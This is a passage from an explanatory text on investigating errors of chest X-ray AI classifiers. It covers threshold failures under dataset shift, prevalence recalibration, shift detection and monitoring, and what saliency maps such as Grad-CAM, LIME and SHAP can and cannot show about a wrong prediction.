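Replay can show that the score is what the developers intended and the flag is still wrong. Suppose films at a new hospital have lower contrast, which lowers every logit by 2. The films' ranking by score stays the same, so the AUROC does not change, but a film that would have scored 0.62 now scores 0.18 and is no longer flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

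Something similar happened at Stanford, where DenseNet-121 missed nearly all the edema although it still ranked the films well. Chapagai and colleagues had chosen each threshold to maximise F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, on NIH films. Between the NIH and Stanford films, DenseNet-121's sensitivity for cardiomegaly fell from 0.409 to 0.136, while ViT-B/16's sensitivity for atelectasis rose from 0.495 to 0.700. A hospital therefore can't fix such a system by raising or lowering all the thresholds together.

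The Hanoi test set has 246 films with pneumonia. DenseNet-121 flagged pneumonia on 26 films, so its sensitivity was at most 10.6%. ViT-B/16 flagged 54, so its sensitivity was at most 22.0%. Both networks had a higher average AUROC in Hanoi than at the NIH, so anyone who looked only at that average would have expected the move to go well.

Nazim-E-Alam (2026) found a more extreme failure in children, according to a software company's blog post, PYCAD's *Pediatric CXR Model Ranks Abroad, Frozen Threshold Barely Fires*. The network trained on films from Guangzhou, in China, and its threshold was the most specific one that still gave at least 90% sensitivity on a separate set of Guangzhou films:

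| Test films | AUROC | Sensitivity at the Guangzhou threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou | 0.976 | 95.1% |
| Bangladesh | 0.798 | 6.2% |
| Vietnam | 0.742 | 0% |

The threshold was 0.9999728. If a settings file rounded the threshold to four decimals, it would become 1.0000 and the system would never flag anyone. A more lenient threshold, also chosen without the foreign films, raised sensitivity to 69.0% in Bangladesh but only to 15.9% in Vietnam. The AUROC also fell, so the threshold was only part of the problem.

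When sensitivity has collapsed, an investigator can distinguish a threshold problem from a ranking problem by measuring the AUROC on a sample of labelled local films. If the AUROC is close to the developers' figure, the threshold is the likely cause. If the AUROC has also fallen, the network is worse at ranking local films with pneumonia above those without it, and changing the threshold can't fix that.

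Setting a new threshold can raise sensitivity but lower specificity. Nazim-E-Alam used 163 labelled films from Bangladesh for Platt recalibration, which replaces the logit *z* with *az* + *b* and chooses *a* and *b* to fit the labels. On the remaining films, sensitivity rose to 88.3%, but specificity fell to 47.9%, and the system flagged 78.5% of the films. These figures imply that about 73% of those films showed pneumonia. At a clinic where 2% of patients have pneumonia, only about 3% of flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. When Nazim-E-Alam repeated the procedure with 200 different samples of 163 films, sensitivity recovered consistently but specificity varied widely.

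A hospital without local labels may still be able to improve its threshold if it knows how common pneumonia is. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) tests this on children's films, using balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity. Thresholds tuned on development films gave 0.787 on the test films, and the best possible thresholds, chosen with the test labels, gave 0.870. A rule that used only the share of test films with pneumonia reached 0.863, which is 92% of the possible gain. A hospital would have to estimate that share, and a poor estimate would lower its accuracy.

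### Prevalence, covariate and mixed shift

A dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was developed on and the data it meets in use. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, distinguish three kinds, which need different remedies. In the definitions below, *X* is the film and *Y* is the label:

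- Prevalence shift: the disease becomes more or less common, so *P*(*Y*) changes, but films of patients with pneumonia look the same as before, and so do films of patients without it. *P*(*X*|*Y*) stays fixed.
- Covariate shift: the films change, so *P*(*X*) changes, but a film of a given appearance means the same as before. *P*(*Y*|*X*) stays fixed. A new scanner causes one form of covariate shift, called acquisition shift, and a different mix of men and women causes another.
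- Mixed shift: prevalence and the appearance of the films both change.

Roschewitz and colleagues mistakenly write that *P*(*Y*|*X*) also stays fixed under prevalence shift. If pneumonia becomes rarer but looks the same, a patient with a given film is less likely to have it than before. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines this shift correctly, calling it "label shift". It also describes concept drift, in which the films stay the same but their relation to the label changes, for example because doctors adopt new guidelines.

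Prevalence shift alone can't explain the Hanoi results. Pneumonia was more than six times as common there as in the NIH test films (8.2% against 1.3%), so under a pure prevalence shift a useful classifier would have flagged a larger share of the films. DenseNet-121 instead flagged 0.9% of the Hanoi films, compared with at least 1.8% at the NIH. Either the films or the meaning of the label must have changed too. All the Hanoi films are PA views, compared with 62% of the NIH test films, and the labels come from different sources. The data don't show how much each difference contributed.

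### Recalibrating when pneumonia is rarer

The invented hospital used earlier had 100 pneumonia patients among 1,000. If it gives the same classifier to a clinic where only 20 in 1,000 have pneumonia, and sensitivity stays at 0.80 and specificity at 0.90, the counts become:

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No pneumonia | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

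Only 16 of the 114 flags are correct, or 14%, compared with 47% at the hospital. Accuracy doesn't reveal this drop, because it rises slightly, from 89.0% to 89.8%. An investigator who replays one of the 98 false alarms may find no faulty component, because a classifier with this specificity will raise that many false alarms in such a population.

Recalibration adjusts the scores to the new prevalence. If *p* was a correct probability at the old prevalence π, the correct probability *p*′ at the new prevalence π′ follows from Bayes' theorem:

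ln[*p*′ / (1 − *p*′)] = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] + ln[π′ / (1 − π′)] − ln[π / (1 − π)]

Lowering the prevalence from 10% to 2% subtracts about 1.69 from every logit, so a score of 0.62 becomes 0.23. If the clinic considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, it should flag patients whose probability of pneumonia is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.10. That threshold corresponds to an uncorrected score of about 0.38. A patient with an uncorrected score of 0.30 should therefore be flagged at the hospital but not at the clinic, even though the films are equally suspicious.

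Recalibration leaves the films in the same order, so it can't improve the AUROC.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) tested a more general method on 30 medical image tasks, including X-rays. A hospital first estimates its prevalence, for example from patient records. It then replaces each logit *z* with *z*/*t* + *b*, fitting *t* and *b* on the developers' labelled data with each class weighted by its prevalence at the hospital divided by its prevalence in that data. It then picks the decision with the lowest expected loss and checks the result on local cases.

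Godau and colleagues tested networks trained on the original data, varying the ratio between the most common and rarest classes in the test data from 1 to 10. The full method kept calibration error close to zero at every ratio. Dividing the logits by *t* alone did not, because it can't shift them all up or down together. On average, recalibration reduced the expected cost of decisions by 25%, and it still helped when the prevalence estimates were slightly wrong. Thresholds tuned on the development data did not transfer to the test data. Of 53 publications that used the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibration.

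These tests changed the prevalence by resampling existing images, so each disease looked the same as before. In real clinics, the appearance of disease may differ too. Patients who walk into a clinic probably have milder pneumonia, with fainter opacities on their films, than those in an emergency department. Sensitivity would then fall along with prevalence, and the formula would give the wrong answer.

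### Telling the shifts apart without labels

A hospital that applies a prevalence correction to a scanner problem can make its classifier worse. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore developed a procedure that identifies the kind of shift by comparing new films with a reference set from the classifier's validation, without labels for the new ones:

1. Compare the classifier's scores on the two sets. Separately, compare the films themselves, using numerical summaries from a second network that learned to describe images without any disease labels. If neither comparison finds a significant difference, stop.
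2. Estimate the prevalence in the new films from the classifier's scores.
3. Resample the reference films so that they have this prevalence.
4. Compare the image summaries again. If the difference has gone, call it a prevalence shift.
5. If the difference remains, the films have changed. Compare the scores again. If they differed before the resampling but no longer do, call it a mixed shift. Otherwise, call it a covariate shift.

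The first step needs both comparisons because each misses shifts that the other detects. Comparing scores worked best for changes in prevalence but detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients. Comparing summaries from networks trained without labels detected an average of 85% of those changes with 250 new films, and all of them with 1,000.

Roschewitz and colleagues tested the procedure on two chest X-ray collections, the RSNA pneumonia set and PadChest, and on mammograms and photographs of the retina. With 500 new images, it correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts and 89% of acquisition shifts, averaged over the collections they tested for each. With 1,000, it identified 95% of prevalence shifts. Mixed shifts were harder to identify. When the proportion of women and the prevalence changed together, the procedure was correct 97% of the time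 on the RSNA set with 1,000 new films, but only 75% of the time on PadChest with the same number. When the scanner and the prevalence changed together on PadChest, it was correct 77% of the time.

The weak point is the second step, which estimates prevalence by assuming that films with and without pneumonia look as they did before. A covariate shift can break that assumption. If a fault lowers all the scores, the estimate may suggest that pneumonia has become rarer. In Hanoi, where DenseNet-121 raised few flags although pneumonia was common, the procedure might have been misleading. Roschewitz and colleagues also created their shifts by selecting existing films in different proportions, and the shifts in a hospital are less tidy. A result of "covariate shift" does not show whether the patients or the scanner changed, so somebody still has to check the records and the image handling.

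### Whether a shift did any harm

Detecting a shift does not show that the classifier got worse, let alone that the shift caused its error on a particular patient. In the tests above, a change in the proportion of women was easy to detect in the films but had little effect on the distribution of scores. An alarm about this change would have been correct, but it would not have shown that anyone received a wrong result.

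Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) show in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* why estimating the harm from a distribution shift requires knowing its source. Their main example is a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded listening can fall because customers listen less or because a database fault fills in zeros. The records may look the same in both cases, but only a real drop means more customers are about to leave.

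They compared two ways to estimate the model's F1 without new labels. Importance weighting gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new ones, which makes sense if the customers changed. Optimal transport matches new cases to old ones and carries over the old labels, which makes sense if only the recording changed. The table shows the average error of each estimate, along with the error from assuming that F1 had not changed:

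| What changed | No change assumed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption was correct. When both things changed, both methods did worse than assuming no change at all.

Leest and colleagues instead take old records whose labels are known, apply the fault to them, reweight them to match the current population, and measure how well the model does. They then repeat the test without the fault to estimate how much a repair would help. Across twelve public datasets with simulated missing values, the average error in the estimated F1 was 0.026, compared with 0.048 when assuming no change. In a simulated twelve-week example, one fault affected a substantial share of the records, but repairing it would have helped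 little, and repairing another would have lowered F1.

All their data were tables of numbers, and they mostly assumed that engineers had already identified each fault. A hospital could still use the same design for X-rays. If its software failed to invert 5% of films, the hospital could take a labelled set, weight it to match its current patients and views, and count the classifier's errors with and without 5% of the films left uninverted. The difference would show how many errors the fault was likely to cause. A replay would show whether the fault caused the disputed error.

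### What monitoring can establish

Many hospitals may learn of a fault only when a patient's case goes wrong. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They propose regular statistical tests with known error rates, and distinguish tests for changes in the data from tests for a loss of performance.

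Tests for changes in the films or scores need no labels, so a hospital can run them every week. They can show that this month's films differ from the validation films by more than chance would explain, and a breakdown by machine may show where the change began. But the same change can have several causes. The classifier flagged 17% of patients at the invented hospital and 11.4% at the clinic with 2% prevalence. If the hospital's rate fell to 11.4%, pneumonia might have become rarer, or a software update might have lowered the scores of patients who still had it.

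Label-free tests also miss concept drift. If doctors begin to use a stricter definition of pneumonia, the films and scores stay the same, but more of the flags become wrong.

To test for a loss of performance, Dolin and colleagues compare a measure *M*, such as sensitivity, before and after deployment. The hospital decides in advance on the largest drop, τ, it will tolerate, and raises an alarm if there is strong evidence that *M*(before) − *M*(after) is greater than τ. Dolin and colleagues also propose testing whether the distribution of correct and incorrect predictions across patients has changed, which can reveal a loss confined to one slice.

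Labeling films for such tests takes a lot of radiologists' time when pneumonia is rare. At the clinic, they would have to read about 5,000 randomly chosen films to find 100 patients with pneumonia. If they read only the flagged films, 114 in every 1,000, they would learn how many flags were right but would find none of the patients the classifier missed. A random sample of 200 unflagged films would contain, on average, about one missed patient.

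## What a saliency map shows about a wrong prediction

If a replay reproduces the wrong score and no change of component corrects it, the network received the right image and still scored it wrongly. The investigator then needs to find out which part of the film produced the score. Many commercial systems show a saliency map beside each result, so the map is often the first evidence available. Different methods can produce different maps for the same film, so the investigator needs to know which method the hospital's software uses.

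### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

The simplest method, the class activation map (CAM), suits networks that end the way DenseNet-121 does. Its final feature map is a 10 × 10 grid with 1,024 numbers at each position. The values of one of those numbers across the grid form a channel, which is high wherever some visual pattern occurs. The network averages each channel over the grid, then calculates the logit *z* for each finding by adding up the averages with weights learned for that finding, plus a constant called the bias.

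Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, pointed out that one can apply the same weights before averaging, which gives a value for every cell:

*M*(*u*, *v*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ *A*ₖ(*u*, *v*)

Here *A*ₖ(*u*, *v*) is the value of channel *k* in the cell at position (*u*, *v*), and *w*ₖ is that channel's weight. Software enlarges the grid to the size of the film and colours it in.

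An invented network with a 2 × 2 grid and two channels, weighted 2 and −1, shows the arithmetic:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Channel 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Map (2 × channel 1 − channel 2) | 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.00 |

Averaging first, as the network does, gives 2 × 0.75 − 1 × 0.50 = 1, which is the logit minus the bias. The cells of the map add up to 4, which is that same 1 multiplied by the number of cells. This holds for every film, because it makes no difference whether the network weights the channels before or after averaging them. With *N* cells and a bias *b*:

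Σ *M*(*u*, *v*) = *N*(*z* − *b*)

(Zhou and colleagues add up each channel where DenseNet-121 averages it, and they leave out the bias, so their map adds up to the score itself.)

Grad-CAM extends the idea to networks with other endings. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the learned weights with gradients, which measure how much the logit would change if a channel's value rose slightly in one cell. The method averages these gradients over the grid, uses the averages as weights, and sets negative results to zero:

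αₖ = (1/*N*) Σ ∂*z*/∂*A*ₖ(*u*, *v*)

*L*(*u*, *v*) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ *A*ₖ(*u*, *v*))

In the invented network, raising one cell of channel 1 by 1 raises the channel's average by 0.25 and the logit by 0.5, so α₁ is 0.5. Similarly, α₂ is −0.25. The weighted sums for the four cells are 1, 0.25, −0.25 and 0, and Grad-CAM sets the −0.25 to 0. For a network of this type, then, Grad-CAM is the class activation map divided by the number of cells, with negative values set to 0. Chapagai and colleagues computed both maps for DenseNet-121 on eight NIH films. After rescaling, the two differed by at most 0.000015, on maps that peaked at about 31.

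Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values from Grad-CAM maps because they wanted to find the regions that raise the score for a chosen object, and negative regions in everyday photographs probably belong to other objects. On a chest film, a negative region may be part of the reason the classifier missed pneumonia, but the standard Grad-CAM display hides it.

The grid also limits the map's detail. Each of DenseNet-121's cells spans a tenth of the film's height and width. The smooth contours on the screen come from enlarging these 100 values, so such a map cannot trace the edge of a small opacity.

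### LIME and SHAP

Two other common methods change the film and record what happens to the score. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which works in four steps:

1. Divide the film into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels.
2. Make many copies of the film, each with a random selection of patches blanked out.
3. Run the classifier on every copy.
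4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the score from the patches still visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.

Each patch's coefficient in the formula is the contribution to the score attributed to that patch. Chapagai and colleagues made 1,000 altered copies for each map. Real chest X-rays don't contain blanked patches, so the network may react to a patch's sharp edges as well as to the loss of what was there. The linear formula can also fit poorly if patches affect the score only in combination, although the software can measure the fit.

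SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Suppose a film has a hazy patch and a printed marker. The classifier outputs 0.10 with both hidden, 0.30 with only the patch visible, 0.20 with only the marker visible, and 0.62 with both visible. The patch adds 0.20 if the software reveals it first and 0.42 if it reveals it second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.31. The marker adds 0.10 or 0.32, which averages to 0.21. The two values add up to the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.62.

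*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proves that Shapley values are the only way to give each feature a single additive credit that meets three conditions. The credits add up to the output, a missing feature gets none, and a feature's credit doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature's effect grows or stays the same in every combination. LIME's usual settings don't guarantee all three conditions. *M* regions can be visible or hidden in 2^*M* combinations, so software usually estimates Shapley values from a sample of combinations. The method also needs a definition of "hidden". Chapagai and colleagues used 50 random NIH films as the background, and a different background could give a different map.

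### Why the map is no second opinion

The saliency map of a network like DenseNet-121 comes from the same channels and weights as the score. It breaks the score down by location and adds no new measurement of the patient. If the network mistakes heart failure for pneumonia and gives a high score, the map must contain plenty of evidence "for pneumonia", because the score consists of that evidence. A doctor who takes the bright area as confirmation of the flag is therefore counting the same evidence twice.

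SHAP values also add up to the score, minus a baseline. The identity does not apply to Grad-CAM maps from ViT-B/16, which has no averaging step at the end, but those maps are also computed from the network's own numbers.

A map does contain something that the score lacks, which is where the evidence lies. The invented map of 4, 1, −1 and 0 has the same total as a map with 1 in every cell, so the two films would get the same score, one because of a single spot and the other because of the whole image. Location might therefore help to tell good scores from bad ones. Whether it does is a matter for experiment, and people who call a map "reliable" may mean any of these:

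- The map depends on what the network learned. Randomization tests check this.
- The map highlights the region that radiologists mark. Localization tests check this.
- The map looks different when the output is wrong. Error-detection tests check this.

A saliency map can be faithful to the network and still localize disease poorly. For example, if the network relies on a printed marker, a faithful map highlights the marker. A map can also fall exactly on an opacity that radiologists can see even though the diagnosis is wrong, as when a network mistakes fluid from heart failure for pneumonia.

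### Randomization tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the maps. Randomising the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that stays the same cannot be explaining it. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training set, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

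The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests, as they should. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, barely changed when the weights did. The same was true of a hybrid of Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM. The Guided Backpropagation maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training.

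Some methods were harder to judge by eye. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of a network, integrated gradients (which multiplies gradients by the image itself) still produced a map with a recognisable bird. The signs of the values had become random, so the correlation with the original map was about zero, but the bird's outline carried over from the photograph. Ribs and lung borders could carry over from a chest film in the same way and make a meaningless map look anatomical.

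These experiments used photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Chapagai and colleagues repeated the weight test on 200 NIH chest films. Randomizing only the final layer brought the average rank correlation between old and new Grad-CAM maps to 0.03 for DenseNet-121 and −0.13 for ViT-B/16, so both passed. The DenseNet-121 result is expected because the formula for the map contains the final layer's weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that two versions of SHAP also passed, since their maps changed when the weights did. LIME uses the network's outputs to assign credit to patches, so the credit has to change with the network, but the patches' outlines come from the film and may look sensible regardless.

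The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. Guided Backpropagation fails it, so an investigator whose vendor uses that method can stop reading the map. For a method that passes, the test shows only that the map has something to do with the network.

### Localization tests

The usual localization test is the pointing game. A map scores a hit if its highest point falls inside the area radiologists marked for the finding. The hit rate is the share of findings with a hit.

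*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui et al., 2021) was an early test of seven saliency methods against radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten findings on Stanford films, and three others marked the same films to measure human performance. Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 did best overall, but its hit rate was on average 29.4% lower than the radiologists', and 65.9% lower for lung lesions. The maps were least accurate for small or irregularly shaped findings. The network could also classify a finding very well and still produce a misplaced map. For implanted devices such as tubes and pacemakers, its AUROC was 0.969 but its hit rate was only about 0.36.

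The maps did better on a different measure, the overlap between the highlighted area and the reference outline. For consolidation and atelectasis, they overlapped the reference outlines more than the other radiologists' drawings did. The edge of a consolidation is partly a matter of judgement, and the radiologists didn't agree closely with one another.

Chapagai and colleagues brought this up to date with single networks and films from three sites. On 520 findings at Stanford for which they also had radiologists' points, the radiologists' hit rate was 0.888, DenseNet-121's was 0.575 and ViT-B/16's was 0.381. Over all the findings with a reference outline or box, the hit rates were:

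| Films | Findings marked | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 191 | 0.487 | 0.188 |
| Stanford | 827 | 0.541 | 0.368 |
| Hanoi | 1,243 | 0.327 | 0.224 |

The averages combine findings with very different scores. DenseNet-121 scored 0.964 on the NIH images for enlarged hearts, which are big and always in the same place, and 0.053 on the Hanoi images for thickening of the lung's lining. The peak of ViT-B/16's saliency map never fell on an infiltration in the NIH images. Pneumonia itself is mostly absent from these figures. The Stanford outlines lack it because Saporta and colleagues excluded it because it is a clinical diagnosis, and the Hanoi radiologists recorded it for the film as a whole. The nearest evidence is for consolidation and infiltration.

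Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that a poor hit rate in the pointing game has two possible explanations. Either the network used the wrong part of the film and the map shows this correctly, or the network used the right part and the map is wrong. Both produce the same miss, so an investigator can't determine from the test whether to distrust the network or the map.

### Error-detection tests

For a hospital, the most useful map would be one that looks different when the flag is wrong, because a new patient has no reference outline to compare the map with. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether maps differ in this way, using 303,768 decisions for each network. Each decision judged one film for one of 12 findings. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and the hospital.

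They summed up each map in one number, its anatomical enrichment:

*E* = (share of the map's positive values inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest occupies)

Other software located the lungs and heart on each film, and the team drew a generous boundary around them. Because hospitals frame their films differently, *E* is the share of positive values inside the boundary divided by the share of the image it covers. If the chest fills half the image and contains 80% of the positive values, *E* is 0.80 / 0.50 = 1.6. On a film cropped more tightly, where the chest fills 70% of the image, the same 80% would give only 1.14. An evenly coloured map would score 1.

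They compared enrichment with two measures of the network's own confidence. The first was the margin, the distance between a score's logit and the threshold's logit. A score of 0.62 with a threshold of 0.30 has a margin of 0.49 − (−0.85) = 1.34. The second was how much the output changed when they mirrored the film from left to right. On half of the NIH test patients, they fitted one formula that combined the two confidence measures and another that also included enrichment. They then compared the formulas on the other half and at the new hospitals.

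The table gives each measure's AUROC for ranking correct flags above wrong ones.

| Network and films | Margin alone | Enrichment alone | Change from adding enrichment to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| ViT-B/16, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | +0.000 |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
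| ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

Confidence was a modest guide to which predictions were wrong, and enrichment added almost nothing to it. The largest gain was 0.005 for flags and 0.008 for findings that the networks did not flag, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 anywhere. In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's flags were wrong, compared with 42.1% of the half with the largest margins and 50.3% of the half with the highest enrichment. At the NIH, choosing flags by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping all of them.

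### The reversal in Hanoi

The map was informative in one setting. DenseNet-121's correct flags in Hanoi tended to have higher enrichment than its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.618. But at the NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong. The formula fitted at the NIH therefore treated high enrichment as a sign of error, which made it worse at finding errors in Hanoi than the formula without enrichment. The relationship between enrichment and correctness reversed in much the same way for LIME and SHAP maps, so the reversal is not specific to Grad-CAM.

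Much of the reversal probably comes from the mix of findings. DenseNet-121's flags for an enlarged heart had a median enrichment of 1.94 both at the NIH and in Hanoi, while its flags for infiltration had a median of 1.44 at the NIH and 1.33 in Hanoi. If most heart flags at a hospital are right and most infiltration flags are wrong, high enrichment will seem to predict correctness there, even if it predicts nothing within either finding. If the pattern is reversed, high enrichment will seem to predict errors. Chapagai and colleagues checked each finding separately wherever they had at least 20 correct and 20 wrong flags. Enrichment beat chance in 3 of 20 such groups for DenseNet-121 and in none of 23 for ViT-B/16, whereas the margin beat chance in 14 of the 20 and 18 of the 23.

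For unflagged findings, DenseNet-121's maps were more concentrated on the chest when the network had missed a finding than when the finding was absent. This is probably because many missed findings produce real evidence that falls just short of the threshold, which the margin already reflects. When the team refitted the formulas with local labels, enrichment improved the detection of misses by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for ViT-B/16 at Stanford, and by 0.024 for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. This was the only clear benefit in the study, and a hospital with enough labelled films to obtain it could also use them to set better thresholds.

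### How far these results reach

The main comparisons pool all 12 findings, and pneumonia is a small part of them. DenseNet-121 raised only 26 pneumonia flags in Hanoi, too few to draw any conclusion about pneumonia there. The NIH labels come from reports, so some flags counted as wrong at that hospital were probably right. LIME and SHAP maps take so long to compute that the team made them for at most 500 films per site.

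Enrichment is also a crude summary, because a map on the wrong lung scores as well as a map on the opacity. The chest boundary includes both lungs and the heart, and on average it contained 96% to 99% of the area that radiologists had marked. A radiologist would notice the difference between the two maps at once, but Chapagai and colleagues ran no reader study, so their results don't show how a person would interpret the same maps. Measures other than concentration, such as the disagreement between two saliency methods, might also do better.

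The three saliency methods disagreed considerably. For DenseNet-121, enrichment under Grad-CAM and under SHAP had rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.79, but LIME's correlation with the other two was only 0.06 to 0.45. For ViT-B/16, LIME and SHAP agreed moderately with each other and hardly at all with Grad-CAM. The median Grad-CAM enrichment of ViT-B/16's pneumonia flags at the NIH was 0.61, so by that measure the evidence lay mostly outside the chest. But Grad-CAM seems to be a bad fit for that network, so this result is not enough to conclude that the transformer diagnoses pneumonia from the margins of the film.

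### What a map can still reveal

Saliency maps can still help an investigator, who wants ideas to test and can tolerate some wrong ones. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky". Ten students said they trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME maps of the same pictures, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

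The experiment favoured the maps because the researchers had planted the cue, the snow lay apart from the animal, and the students had all taken a course in machine learning. A printed "PORTABLE" in the corner of a chest film is similarly easy to spot, since it has a definite location and no radiologist would call it a sign of pneumonia. Many shortcuts are harder to see on a map. A network that has learned the contrast typical of one hospital's machine is using a property of the whole image, so there is no particular region for a map to highlight. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that calls sepia photographs "retro", which no selection of patches can explain. A map without a suspicious spot therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut.

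A spot outside the chest is more surprising for some networks than for others. Fewer than 3% of DenseNet-121's flags had an enrichment below 1, so finding one is unusual. For ViT-B/16's Grad-CAM maps, the figure was 21% to 51%, depending on the hospital, so the same observation means little.

### Reading the map of a disputed film

The investigator should open the map only after the panel has recorded its readings, since a coloured patch would influence those readings. It helps to ask the vendor for the underlying numbers, including the negative ones. Display software usually scales each map to its own maximum, so a film with a score of 0.01 can have as red a spot as one with 0.99. Maps for other findings on the same film are also useful. If the maps for pneumonia and edema coincide, the pneumonia map doesn't show what the network uses to distinguish the two diagnoses.

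| Error | Pattern in the map | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Strongest evidence on a marker, a border or another spot outside the lungs | The network uses a shortcut |
| | Evidence on an opacity that the panel also saw | The network is right about the finding and wrong about the disease, perhaps because its training labels mixed the two |
| | Evidence on lung that the panel called clear | The network reacts to normal anatomy, or the panel overlooked something |
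| | Evidence spread thinly over the film | The cause may be a property of the whole image, and the map can't narrow it down |
| Miss | Evidence on the opacity, with a score just below the threshold | A near miss, for which the threshold may be at fault |
| | Evidence on the opacity, and negative values elsewhere | Another part of the film offset the opacity |
| | No evidence on the opacity | The network did not detect it, perhaps because shrinking the film erased it |

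A false alarm is easier to explain than a miss, because the investigator can look in the map for the evidence that raised the score. For a miss, the investigator has to explain why the score was low. The positive part of the map shows what little evidence there was for pneumonia, which may be irrelevant, and the explanation may lie in the negative part or in the model's bias term.

For a network like DenseNet-121, the class activation map can be used to calculate exactly how much each cell contributes to the logit. Suppose the invented network had a bias of −3. Its logit would be 1 − 3 = −2 and its score 0.12, so it would probably not flag the film, although the map has a strong peak at the top left. Dividing each cell by four gives its contribution to the logit: 1, 0.25, −0.25 and 0. Without the negative cell, the score would still have been only 0.15, so that cell did not cause the miss.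 The peak was too weak to overcome the bias. An investigator who saw only the coloured map might have concluded that the network detected the opacity and wondered why it did not flag the film.

Even an exact saliency map explains the score only in terms of grid cells. Each cell's value depends on a wide area of the image around it, so a bright cell over the lower lung doesn't necessarily mean that the pixels directly beneath it mattered. The map also can't prove that the score would have been different without the highlighted region. Testing that requires altering the region and running the classifier again.

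### The charge of false reassurance

In a 2021 article, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made the best-known case against using saliency maps in patient care. Chapagai and colleagues summarise the article as arguing that explanations produced after a prediction give false reassurance about individual patients.

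A saliency map shows where the network responded but not why. If the map highlights a hazy area in the lower right lung, a doctor will assume the network found consolidation, but the map would look the same if the network had reacted to the edge of a rib there. In the measurements at the NIH, Stanford and Hanoi, wrong flags usually had maps as anatomically plausible as those of correct flags. A plausible map should therefore barely change a doctor's confidence in a flag. In a randomized study that Chapagai and colleagues cite, explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model.

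Saliency maps can still be defended as a way to expose a bad network. The students who spotted the snow did not need the map to be right about every photograph. But hospitals display the maps to help doctors decide about individual patients, and this defense does not cover that use.

More validation would expose some bad methods, but it might not make the maps trustworthy. The review *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* found that only ten of the studies it covered, or 8%, had people check the explanations. It recommends that at least two radiologists confirm that the maps are plausible before a hospital uses them for high-stakes diagnoses. However, plausibility did not separate right flags from wrong ones, so radiologists could approve maps that give no warning of errors. A stricter measure, such as overlap with the actual opacity, would require a radiologist to mark the opacity on each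 new film, and the hospital would then know whether the flag was right without using the map.

*Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, another review, takes a middle position and advises treating maps as support for a decision rather than as proof that a model is safe. This works for an investigator, who can test what a map suggests. A doctor in an emergency department has no time for such tests, so in that setting there is little practical difference between support and proof.

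### Classifiers built from prototypes

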